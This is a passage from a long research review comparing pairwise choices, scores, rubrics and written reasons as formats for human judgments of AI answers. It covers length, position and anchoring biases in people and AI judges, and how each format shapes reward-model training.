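| Levels in the right order after pooling | 91% | 57% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

(The second row averages the paper's figures for the three pairs of levels. Ties between rubric scores count as half right.)

A single choice was right about two times in three. The correlation of 0.908 looks much better because it reflects many choices pooled together. Each task had about 17 choices between any two levels. If each choice is right 66.9% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 17 choices is right about 93% of the time. The same calculation raises the other format's 54.2% only to 64%, so pooling widens the gap between the formats.

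The two measures also have different baselines, since chance is 50% for single judgments and 0 for a correlation. If we rescale the pooled results so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, 91% becomes 0.82 and 57% becomes 0.14, close to the reported correlations. A developer who collects one judgment per pair should expect a result near the 66.9%.

Pooling did little to improve the rubric results because the lawyers gave answers from different levels the same points in about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria. With more lawyers, the average rubric score would be more precise, but it still wouldn't include points for a quality the rubric left out. Yang and colleagues accept that other rubrics might have done better. The study also provides little evidence about sliders like PRISM's, because the lawyers never gave an answer a single overall score.

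### How much of the advantage was length?

In the original pairs, the answer from the higher level was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. They kept the excellent answer but replaced the weaker one with a new version that was the longer of the two. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

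To estimate the effect of length, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer as much as being shorter later hurt it, and that nothing else had changed. Under these assumptions, length explains the whole fall in the excellent answer's win rate, and half of that fall, 13.3 percentage points, is what length had added to the original rate. The original rate was 20.3 points above chance, so about 66% of this advantage was associated with length. The margin of error is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

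Under the same assumptions, the excellent answer would win 57.0% of the time if length were balanced, which isn't far above the 54.2% for rubrics. However, rubrics may also favour longer answers, and the follow-up did not test rubrics. A preference for length isn't necessarily a bias, since careful legal analysis takes space. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have chosen quickly partly because they relied on shortcuts such as length.

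The study also shows why agreement and accuracy need separate measures. When two lawyers compared the same two levels on the same task, they favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time, almost exactly the rate that independent errors would produce (0.669² + 0.331² = 0.557). Rubric scores had a moderate reliability of 0.44, based on 206 scores given to answers that more than one lawyer had scored. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because lawyers who made choices nearly always saw different versions of the answers. Still, someone who looked only at agreement might have picked the rubrics, which were worse at recovering the intended order.

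### Where scores are as reliable as choices

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, found no such advantage for pairwise choice. Sixteen students scored 800 German-to-English translations on a five-point scale, and 14 students chose between the same translations in 400 pairs, with "no preference" as an option. Both groups judged some items twice. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha.

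| | Between people | With oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point scores | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Five-point scores, standardised for each person | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Pairwise choices | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Standardised scores, 8 most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Pairwise choices, 5 most consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |

People agreed with each other about equally in the two formats. Standardising the scores raised agreement between scorers, which suggests some had favoured different parts of the scale. Choices have no equivalent correction. People seemed to repeat their choices more consistently than their scores, but with so few raters the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

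A later summary, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), reports that scores were more reliable than pairwise choices, at 0.51 against 0.39. Those figures are from the bottom two rows of the table, which show the results after Kreutzer and colleagues removed half of the people who gave scores and nearly two thirds of those who made pairwise choices, using a different cut-off for each group. The unfiltered results are a fairer comparison, and they are nearly equal for the two formats.

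Newer evidence from people is mixed. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study agreed with each other about equally in both formats, while the art experts in Zhao and colleagues' study agreed more when comparing.

With AI raters, which format is more reliable depends on how researchers extract the scores. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had language models judge political texts on qualities such as how negative a campaign advertisement was. Pairwise comparisons worked better than asking a model for a number from 1 to 9, because the models gave the same few numbers repeatedly. But averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, matched or beat the comparisons. People can't report such probabilities, although standardising their scores addresses a similar weakness.

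### When comparing beats scoring

Scores can be sorted into an order, so they can also be used to judge which of two things is better. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether they do this at least as accurately as direct choices. They used seven tasks, each given to 100 online workers. Some workers estimated a number for every item, while others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the higher number. The researchers then turned the estimates into choices and compared the error rates.

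| Task | Error when choosing | Error when scoring | Median time, choosing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
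| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

(Search results and taglines had no correct answers, so "error" there means disagreement between workers.)

Choosing produced fewer errors every time, though the advantage was small for taglines and search results, the two tasks most like judging AI answers. Shah and colleagues infer from the difference in errors that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed six of the tasks and found that the evidence of a difference between choices and converted scores was strongest in the more subjective tasks. The formats can therefore produce different results even when neither is much noisier than the other.

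Choosing took less time in total because workers had fewer questions to answer. For ten taglines, a worker made five choices or gave ten scores. Each choice took longer, at about 50 seconds compared with about 34 for each score.

The format with fewer errors doesn't always give better estimates, because a score carries more information than a choice. Shah and colleagues estimated the true values for three tasks from five workers in each format. Choices gave much better estimates of distances, with a squared error of 0.168 against 0.330 for scores, but scores were very slightly better for spelling, at 0.350 against 0.358. Choices give better estimates if they are accurate enough to make up for carrying less information. The researchers advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

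Scores also make it possible to compare items that choices leave unconnected. In the models Shah and colleagues use, items share a scale only if comparisons link them, directly or through other items. Preference datasets normally compare only answers to the same prompt, so choices alone can't show whether people liked the best answer to one prompt more than the worst answer to another. Scores can show this to the extent that people use the scale consistently.

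### Do people repeat their choices?

When prompts have no known answers on which to pilot a format, researchers can still ask people the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this with ten people who had judged pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions. Three days later, they judged some of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Rate | Approximate margin of error |
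|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | ±13 points |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | ±18 points |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | ±11 points |

The margins of error are calculated here from the counts and are probably too narrow, because each person contributed several judgments. The difference between strong and slight preferences is plausible, but it could be due to chance in a sample this small. The number of people who reversed their preference is also unclear, because a move to "about the same" counted as a change.

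The researchers tested their reward model on only the "much better" judgments, 291 of the 821 usable ones. This is reasonable for a test that needs clear signals, but it would distort a study of disagreement. If Ana and Ben had called their mild preferences "slightly better", the filter would have removed the majority's judgments and kept only Chandra's.

### When there is no correct order

If people disagree about the distance between two cities, somebody is wrong, but disagreement about a religious answer to a grieving person may be what the study was supposed to find. Kraus and Kroll describe a range of tasks, from counting the words in a document to recognizing sexist language, in which people must increasingly draw on their own experience and beliefs. They expect real disagreement on the more subjective tasks, but warn that even there some of it comes from fatigue, unclear instructions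 and accidental mistakes.

Good instructions and practice rounds can reduce those errors. But if the instructions define a good answer too precisely, people apply the researchers' definition instead of reporting their own views, as the television study shows. Asking people to repeat judgments avoids this problem because it measures their consistency without telling them what to prefer.

A simple model shows how repeats separate error from real disagreement. Suppose that each person truly prefers one of two answers and that everyone makes independent errors at the same rate. Let s be how often people repeat their own choice, b how often two people agree, and d the share of pairs of people who truly prefer different answers. Two people with the same preference agree as often as one person repeats a choice, which is s. Two people with opposite preferences agree only when exactly one of them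 makes an error, which happens 1 − s of the time. Therefore

b = (1 − d) × s + d × (1 − s), which gives d = (s − b) / (2s − 1)

Suppose two people agree 60% of the time. If people repeat 82% of their own choices, then d, the share of pairs of people who really want different things, is 0.34, as it would be in a population split 78 to 22. If people repeat only 68%, as in the memory study, d falls to 0.22. Without data on repeated choices, 60% agreement is compatible with any d from 0, if all the disagreement is error, to 0.40, if none of it is.

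The margin of error on the 68% runs from about 57% to 79%, so d could be anywhere from zero to a third. People who remember their first choice when they repeat it will also seem more consistent than they are, which inflates the estimate of real disagreement, while people who change their minds lower it. Better estimates needn't be expensive. If about 930 people each repeated one choice, the margin on 68% would fall to 3 points either way. PRISM had 1,500 participants, so one planned repeat from each would have been more than enough for an overall figure, though not for separate figures for each prompt or group.

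### What four answers yield

A developer with four answers to a prompt can collect very different amounts of data from one person.

| Task for the rater | Answers to read | Comparisons obtained | Most information about the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two of the four | 2 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Pick the best of four | 4 | 3 | 2 bits |
| Rank all four | 4 | 6 | 4.6 bits |
| Score all four | 4 | up to 6, fewer with ties | 4.6 bits without ties, plus the gaps |
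| Judge all six pairs separately | 4, each shown three times | 6 | 6 bits |

Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, but these contain less information than six separate choices could. Six separate choices can provide up to six bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Four answers can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a ranking provides at most 4.6 bits. The comparisons' errors are also correlated, as they are for the three pairs from a best-of-four choice. Holmes and colleagues cite a finding that treating such comparisons as independent barely changes the resulting scale but makes it look more reliable than it is.

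Separate choices can be inconsistent, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A ranking can't record this kind of inconsistency, so some of the extra information in six separate choices is about the rater's reliability. That information may be useful, but the rater has to look at every answer three times to provide it.

For long answers, reading probably takes most of the rater's time. Once a rater has read four answers, ranking or scoring them takes little longer than picking the best, and it yields six comparisons instead of three. A single pairwise choice requires the most reading per comparison, at two answers, while picking the best of four requires 1.3 and ranking or scoring all four requires 0.7.

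### The price of a judgment

The time that comparisons save depends on the number of answers. With three answers, the lawyers took about 6 minutes to make three choices and about 14 to give three rubric scores. But the number of pairs grows faster than the number of answers. At the same speeds, judging all 15 pairs of six answers would take 29 minutes, while scoring the six answers with a rubric would take 28. With more than six answers, comparing is faster only if the developer skips some of the pairs. However, comparisons don't require anyone to write a rubric, and they may need less training.

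Who makes the judgment can affect the cost more than the format does. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125 an hour, or about $4 per choice and $10 per rubric score. They valued the time of lawyers from partner firms at $1,000 an hour, or about $32 per choice and $79 per rubric score. Online participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study earned $14 an hour for sessions of roughly 30 minutes. That comes to about 74 cents per usable judgment, including the time participants spent describing themselves to the system, or about $2.10 for each of the "much better" judgments that the researchers kept for testing.

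Paying a flat rate per task can hide the cost of a slower format, because the raters absorb it by earning less per hour. Shah and colleagues paid workers 20 cents per task whether they chose or scored. In the spelling task, that worked out to $5.00 an hour for the typical worker who chose and $1.37 for the typical worker who scored.

A coarser scale can make scoring faster. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) report that examiners find it slow and difficult to settle on an exact mark within a broad level. They designed a scheme that records only the level, expecting that the time saved could allow for more markers. Using a coarser scale and more raters could also suit AI answers scored one at a time, where a finer scale adds little precision and another rater's opinion is worth more.

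Asking for more than a choice adds seconds to minutes to each judgment. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers estimated that naming an amount of money took 6 to 10% longer than choosing alone. Written reasons take much longer. Community Alignment's reasons averaged 53 words, which would take about 80 seconds to type at 40 words a minute, not counting time to think. At $14 an hour, the typing alone would cost about 31 cents per reason.

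In Community Alignment, annotators gave reasons for 44% of the 233,319 comparisons, or roughly 103,000 choices. If those reasons averaged 53 words overall, annotators spent about 2,300 hours typing them. An auditor reading 240 words a minute would need almost 380 hours to read them all once. Checking each reason against the conversation and the four answers would take several times as long, which helps to explain why the project audited only samples.

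## How do anchors, order and position shift the answers?

Asking people the same question twice exposes random mistakes, but not an influence that works the same way both times. If something about a page makes the left-hand answer more appealing, people will tend to pick that answer both times, and they will agree with each other more often because the page influences them all.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number or example one has just seen. It mainly distorts scores, since choosing between two answers involves no number. Carry-over is the influence of earlier items or questions on later ones. It is worst when people score answers one at a time, because the previous answer may be their only point of comparison. In a pairwise choice, someone who has become stricter after reading several excellent answers will judge both answers more harshly, so most of the effect cancels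 out.

Position bias is a preference for a place on the screen, such as the left or the top. It is most serious for pairwise and best-of-four choices, because a bias that would move a slider score by only two points can decide a choice between two nearly equal answers.

### What an anchor did to ratings of chatbots

Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested anchoring on 77 online workers. The workers read 50 Reddit conversations, each with replies from three small language models, and rated every reply for readability and for coherence, meaning whether it fitted the conversation. They could type any number as a rating.

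A random group of 41 workers also saw a standard reply with a value of 100 for both qualities. The other 36 saw neither the reply nor the number. In each group, some workers rated both qualities on one screen and others on separate screens.

| | Average score, without and with anchor | Consistency on readability | Consistency on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both qualities on one screen | 58.9 and 72.9 | 0.74 and 0.92 | 0.76 and 0.86 |
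| One quality per screen | 61.3 and 69.0 | 0.87 and 0.84 | 0.15 and 0.73 |

(Consistency is an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when scores vary mainly because the replies differ and close to 0 when they vary mainly for other reasons.)

The anchor raised the average score by 14 points when both qualities appeared on the same screen and by 8 points when they didn't. Consistency rose in three of the four comparisons and fell slightly in the other.

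With both qualities on one screen, nearly all of the difference in average scores came from workers who took longer than average. They averaged 39.7 without the anchor and 72.4 with it, while faster workers averaged 71.2 and 73.5. The groups were small, and only seven of the slower workers had no anchor, so a few harsh scorers could have produced much of the gap. (The paper gives this group as 11 people in one table and 7 in another, but only 7 fits the overall average.) Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the number or the example caused the effect, because workers always saw them together.

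### Why agreement can rise without accuracy

Suppose an anchor of 100 draws everyone's score halfway towards it. If Ana would have given a reply 40 and Ben would have given it 80, they now give it 70 and 90, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20. If researchers count scores within 20 points of each other as agreement, Ana and Ben now count as agreeing, although neither has judged the reply more accurately.

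This pull also halves the gap between good and bad replies, so it would probably have little effect on an intraclass correlation, which compares the two kinds of variation. Something else must therefore explain the higher consistency in the experiment. The anchor may simply have given people who could type any number a common unit, which would be harmless. A more worrying possibility is that the example gave everyone the same idea of a good reply. If workers scored how closely each reply resembled the standard one, they would agree with each other even if resemblance was a poor guide to coherence.

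That would be especially damaging in a study of disagreement. If the secular answer B appeared as the standard, with a value of 100, Ben might mark down the religious answer A for being different. The ratings from Ana, Ben and Chandra would then agree more, but the data would no longer show that Ben preferred A.

Reference answers for calibrating scales avoid part of this problem if raters, rather than the researcher, score them, because those scores show how each rater uses the scale.

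### Earlier questions and earlier items

The order of questions about a single item can change the answers. In an experiment reported in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Jacob Beck and colleagues asked people to label tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. People labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, 39.3% when it came second, and 41.3% when both questions were on one screen. Perhaps some people who had called a tweet offensive felt they had already registered their objection.

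Attribute ratings could have the same weakness. Someone who has marked an answer down as unhelpful because of a false claim may be more lenient when rating its factuality next. The halo effect would instead make the two ratings more alike, so the net result is hard to predict.

Order also matters when a study collects both scores and choices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators scored two answers on several qualities, then said which was better and by how much. After the researchers combined the annotators' judgments, the preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness scores, whereas Bansal and colleagues found only a weak match between scores and choices. But people who have just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 may feel obliged to prefer the first, so some of the match may be carry-over from the scoring. Asking half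 the annotators to choose before scoring would help to measure this effect.

Carry-over between items is harder to detect. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had three annotators use a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how subjective 1,000 texts were. Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again, and their new scores correlated with their old ones at only 0.58 and 0.42. One annotator said in an interview that, after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next text as more objective as a result.

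Gailit and colleagues suggest that such context effects explain some of the disagreement, because each annotator saw the texts in a different random order. They cite a 2024 paper by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, as evidence of similar effects in labelling hate speech. However, their own study didn't isolate the effect of context. They also chose 220 of the 250 texts because the original scores conflicted sharply. Those scores probably contained unusually large errors, so many would have changed on a second attempt even if context had no influence.

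Because the texts appear in random order, researchers could run a better test without collecting new data. A text's subjectivity should have no relationship with the next text's score unless order affects scoring. Researchers could check whether the other annotators' average rating of each text predicts the score that follows. A negative relationship would support the annotator's account.

### Do people favour one side of the screen?

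The largest direct check found no overall preference for either position. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) examined a dataset of 27,734 entries with randomly ordered answers, and people preferred the second answer almost exactly 50% of the time. This rules out a substantial bias shared by everyone, but different people could still have opposite biases that cancel out.

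Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the second answer slightly more often than the first, in 41.6% of tasks compared with 36.5%. The researchers suggest that the second answer may have made a stronger impression because people saw it later, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The helpfulness scores also favoured the second answer, in 39.3% of tasks compared with 33.9% for the first. These scores don't establish that the second answers were better, because annotators had both answers when scoring and position could have affected the scores too.

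Showing each pair in both orders separates the effect of position from that of quality. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) did this for 10% of the pairs in *PARIKSHA*, a study of 30 models across ten Indian languages. On average, over 90% of the human verdicts stayed the same after the swap, and the researchers conclude that position bias was very low. But each verdict combined three people's votes, which hides some individual inconsistency. Many of the pairs were also probably easy, because some models wrote these languages badly and few people will choose an unintelligible answer because of its position.

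*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a less reassuring figure. Crowdworkers compared pairs of AI answers in both orders. They picked the more popular position both times, whichever answer was there, in 20% of cases, compared with about 25% for random picks.

That rate can occur without position bias. If someone with no such bias picks the answer they prefer only 72% of the time, they will pick the first answer in both orders whenever they choose their preferred answer when it comes first but not when it comes second. This happens 0.72 × 0.28 = 20% of the time. They will pick the second answer in both orders equally often. Position bias shows up as a difference between these two rates. The AI model Vicuna, for example, picked the first answer both times in 32% of pairs and the second in 17%. The 15-point difference means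 that it picked the first answer about 57.5% of the time overall.

Position may matter more in a longer list. In 2009 Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, switched from listing equally rated answers oldest first to ordering them at random. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change as a natural experiment. An older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it came first than when the order was random, and the preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers. People wrote these answers, and visitors could stop reading when they found a good one. Paid annotators are supposed to read everything, but a tired annotator facing four long answers may also stop at the first good one.

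### Position bias in AI judges is a separate problem

AI judges often have a much stronger position bias than people, and different models favour different positions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the second answer more than 60% of the time on the same data where people showed no overall bias. Newer models may behave differently.

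A direct comparison also found that order affected two AI models more than people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gave the models a task from an earlier psychology experiment about a man and a woman in various professions. The order in which the man and woman appeared accounted for 0.2% of the variation in people's scores, which was not statistically significant. It accounted for 11.6% of the variation in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores and 26.9% in GPT-4o's.

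*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that position bias in AI judges was more noticeable when the two models being compared were close in quality, and could almost disappear when they were far apart. The same is plausible for people, since a slight preference for one side matters most when they have little other reason to choose. Tests of human position bias should therefore include pairs of similar quality, such as the answers in PRISM's later turns.

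### How often style flips an AI judge's verdict

Pairwise choice may also give more influence to features that shouldn't matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this with four AI judges from the Llama and Qwen families. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a different tone without changing its facts. They then checked whether the judge switched to the rewritten answer.

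| Change to the losing answer | Pairwise preferences that flipped | Preferences from single scores that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier and more complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More polite and agreeable | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The judges saw each pair in both orders and the researchers combined the results, so position bias is unlikely to explain the flips. However, the study had no neutral rewrite for comparison. The model that changed the tone may also have made the answers clearer, which would make some of the flips reasonable.

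Scores could also flip less often because they are less sensitive. Among answers that followed their instructions equally well, 85 to 93% of the scores were tied, compared with 2 to 7% of the pairwise judgments. Those ties were correct, but a judge that gave every answer the same score would also never flip.

Another test makes this explanation less convincing. In each pair, one answer followed all its formatting instructions and the other broke some. Scoring and pairwise choice both usually identified the better answer, especially when the worse one broke several instructions. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply but scoring accuracy barely changed. The scores could therefore reflect real differences without being affected much by the change in tone.

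A third answer can also change the comparison between two others. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama models rank answers A, B and C, then replaced C with D. The order of A and B reversed in 7 to 11% of cases when the replaced answer came last, and in 14 to 17% when it came first. If people react similarly, whether they pick A or B as the best of four answers could depend partly on C and D.

None of these experiments tested people. Hsee's work on joint and separate evaluation makes it plausible that people also notice tone more when they can compare two answers. But Hosking and colleagues found that an assertive tone made people less likely to notice factual errors even when they weren't choosing between answers, so scoring answers singly doesn't prevent the problem. Length influenced the lawyers' choices in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, but it may have influenced their rubric scores too. The flip rates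 of 35% and 9% are therefore a reason to run the experiment on people, but they can't be used to estimate its results.

Whether style counts as a distraction also depends on the question. The AI judges in the formatting test were told to judge only the formatting, so preferring a confident tone was an error. PRISM asked people what they personally liked, so preferring confident answers is a legitimate reply.

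### What interface design can correct

PRISM hid the numbers on its slider, which made it harder for participants to remember and reuse an exact score. But they could still see where they had placed the slider, and the first answer they scored could set a standard for the rest. Nobody has compared PRISM's design with an otherwise identical one that shows the numbers, so the benefit is unknown.

The slider's starting point is another possible anchor. Requiring people to move it, as Benjamin and colleagues did, prevents accidental scores of 50, but the middle may still attract scores. Researchers could measure this by randomising the starting point. If half the sliders started at 30 and half at 70, and scores from the second group averaged 4 points higher, the 40-point difference in starting points would have moved scores about a tenth of the way towards the start. Randomising would also keep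 averages across people from favouring a particular answer, but each individual score would still contain the error. A better option may be to show an empty line until the person clicks on it, so that there is no starting point.

Random order keeps carry-over from consistently helping or hurting the same answers, but it doesn't remove the carry-over. Each person sees a different sequence, so some of their disagreement will come from the order. A fixed order would probably raise agreement because everyone would have the same context, but it would also push everyone's scores for an item in the same direction. Random order is usually safer, provided that researchers record the sequence and don't mistake all the extra disagreement for differences in values.

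Randomising where answers appear on the screen cancels the effect of position on the average. Arena randomised whether each model's suggestion appeared at the top or the bottom when comparing code-completion models. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, and being on the left adds 5 percentage points to an answer's share. A will get 65% on the left and 55% on the right, which average to the correct 60%. But the individual records of people who chose by position are still wrong, which matters for training a personal model for each user.

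Showing the same person each pair in both orders can identify some of these records, but it doubles the number of judgments, and people who remember their first choice may repeat it to seem consistent. When a person's choice changes with the order, researchers also can't tell whether position or ordinary error was responsible. Four answers can be shown in 24 orders, but four of those orders (ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB) are enough to put every answer in each position once and directly after every other answer once.

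Practice items let people see a range of good and bad answers before their scores count. This should reduce the influence of the first few items, but people's standards can still drift later. Practice can also introduce its own anchor. If researchers give a "correct" score for each example, they may teach people their own taste. In a study of values, practice answers should cover a wide range without official scores, and the instructions should correct only misunderstandings of the task.

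### When the first score decides what comes next

In PRISM, the model with the highest opening score supplied the rest of the conversation. This made the conversations more natural, but it also made the later data depend on the first scores. If Ana scores four answers at 62, 61, 55 and 40, a one-point lead determines which model she talks to for the rest of the conversation. A lead that small could easily come from random error or the answer's place on the screen.

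The highest of several uncertain scores also tends to be too high. If four answers are equally good and each score has a typical error of 5 points, the winning score will be about 5 points too high on average. A researcher who tracked the winning model over later turns might see its scores fall and wrongly conclude that people had grown tired of it.

Selection also hides disagreement. Suppose one person in five gives a model 90 and everyone else gives it 20. Its opening scores average 34. If only the people who gave it 90 continue talking to it, its later scores may average around 90. Pooling all the turns would then overestimate how much people in general like the model, and the later turns would include almost no ratings from people who dislike it.

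Using only the opening turns avoids this problem, but it leaves no evidence about how the rejected models would have done in a longer conversation. A future version could choose the continuing model at random in one conversation out of ten, or about 800 conversations in a dataset the size of PRISM. A random pick from four would still select the favourite a quarter of the time, so about 600 conversations would continue with a model the participant hadn't ranked first. That is fewer than 30 for each of the 21 models, enough for a rough check on the selection effect but not for reliable comparisons between individual models.

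## Does the format change what a trained model learns?

The format of people's judgments affects a trained model partly through the information that format records and partly through the loss, a formula that measures how far the model is from matching a judgment. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Scores, choices and text need different losses, which can produce opposite rewards from the same disagreement.

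### How each format enters training

Developers train on scores by regression. If r is the reward model's score for an answer and s is a person's score, the loss is

(r − s)²

When several people score the same answer, the prediction with the smallest total loss is the mean of their scores.

For choices, the usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ is that model's S-shaped curve, and the loss shrinks as the chosen answer pulls ahead.

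If people also say how much better the chosen answer is, developers can code "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as m = 1, 2 and 3. The margin loss demands a larger lead for a stronger preference:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The scaled loss counts a stronger preference more heavily, as if the person had made the same choice m times:

−m × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Written reasons don't include a score for a model to learn to predict. Developers can instead train the model to write the reasons, using the negative log probability it assigns to the person's words as the loss. They can also turn the reasons into yes-or-no criteria and train the model to judge whether an answer meets each one.

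The choice of loss can decide which answer a reward model favours. Suppose Ana and Ben call the religious answer A "slightly better" and Chandra calls the secular answer B "much better". A reward model that could give each answer any score would learn the following:

| Data | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slider scores | Regression | B leads by 23 points out of 100 |
| Choices only | Bradley-Terry | A leads by 0.69 |
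| Choices with strength | Margin | A leads by 1.03 |
| Choices with strength | Scaled | B leads by 0.41 |

The last two rows use the same data. The scaled loss gives Chandra a weight of 3 against a combined 2 for Ana and Ben, so B wins. The margin loss limits how much influence each person has on the gap, so Chandra can't outweigh the other two, however strong the preference is.

### Scores and choices for the same answers

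Researchers can compare formats fairly only if people judge the same answers in each one. Wang and colleagues collected such data for *HelpSteer2-Preference* and describe their 2024 experiment as the first matched comparison of the two main kinds of reward model. They trained several versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The overall score is the average accuracy across four categories.

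| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Scores for five qualities | 92.4% |
| Choices only | 91.5% |
| Choices with strength, margin loss | 91.5% |
| Choices with strength, scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness scores, then choices with strength (scaled loss) | 93.7% |

The best score-based model and the best choice-based model performed nearly equally well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information people gave, including how strongly they preferred one answer over the other.

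The results convincingly show a near-tie but don't establish the exact order. An accuracy of 93% on 2,985 items has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The researchers also tried three learning rates for each model, saved several versions during training, and reported whichever did best on RewardBench itself. This inflates every result slightly, by an unknown amount that may differ between rows.

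The gain from combining formats is also small, but another test suggests that it is real. When the researchers replaced people's actual choices with choices inferred from the scores, the four category results averaged 92.9%, no better than with the scores alone. The actual choices therefore seem to have contained information that the scores did not. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, people still consistently preferred one answer.

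Recording how strongly people preferred an answer made little difference to the finished chatbot. The researchers used DPO to train three chatbots directly on the choices, each with a version of the ordinary, margin or scaled loss. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the three scored 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9% respectively, with margins of error of about 3 points. A chatbot that wrote new answers during training and learned from the best reward model's scores reached 85.0%. The training method mattered far more here than the loss, although a single win rate might not show the kind of shift towards important prompts that Whitfill and Slocum looked for using money amounts.

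### What the written justifications added

The same annotators had explained their choices, in about 100 words on average. Wang and colleagues trained a model to read two answers, write a justification like the annotators', and then name the better answer. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 84.0% for the original Llama model and 90.0% for a model trained only to name the better answer. Training on the human reasons therefore brought no overall improvement over training on the choices alone.

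Most of the deficit came from mathematics and code, where accuracy was 84.9% with justifications and 90.9% without. On the harder chat questions, which most resembled the training data, justifications helped slightly (82.2% with them, 80.0% without). Accuracy on those questions fell to 71.7% when each pair had one person's justification instead of justifications from up to three people.

The researchers suspect that a model learns more effectively by inferring why one answer is better than by imitating human explanations. They caution that the dataset was small and that annotators could write their explanations in any form. Wu's swapping experiment suggests another possibility, that some explanations did not describe the real causes of the choices.

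### How the training data lost its disagreements

*HelpSteer2-Preference* can't show which format best preserves disagreement, because Wang and colleagues removed most of it before training. They kept the three most similar judgments of each pair of responses and discarded the pair if those judgments spanned more than two steps. They also discarded pairs whose average rounded to zero. These filters raised the weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, from 0.489 to 0.878.

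On their scale, Ana and Ben's judgments would be −1 and Chandra's would be +3. These judgments span four steps, so the pair would be dropped. If Chandra had only slightly preferred B, the pair would still be dropped, because the average would round to zero.

The filtering improved the benchmark result. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.7% without the limit on the span, and to 92.3% when the researchers also stopped discarding outlying judgments. This makes sense on a test where each question has one correct answer, because a dissenting judgment is usually a mistake. On a question about faith and grief, the same filter would remove the judgments of people whom the model serves badly.

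### What later reward models use

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the successor to this dataset, still recorded choices, how strong each preference was, and short justifications. More than 6,400 annotators judged over 40,000 pairs, and the researchers again filtered out the strongest disagreements. They stopped using RewardBench because the best models were scoring above 95%, which left little room for improvement.

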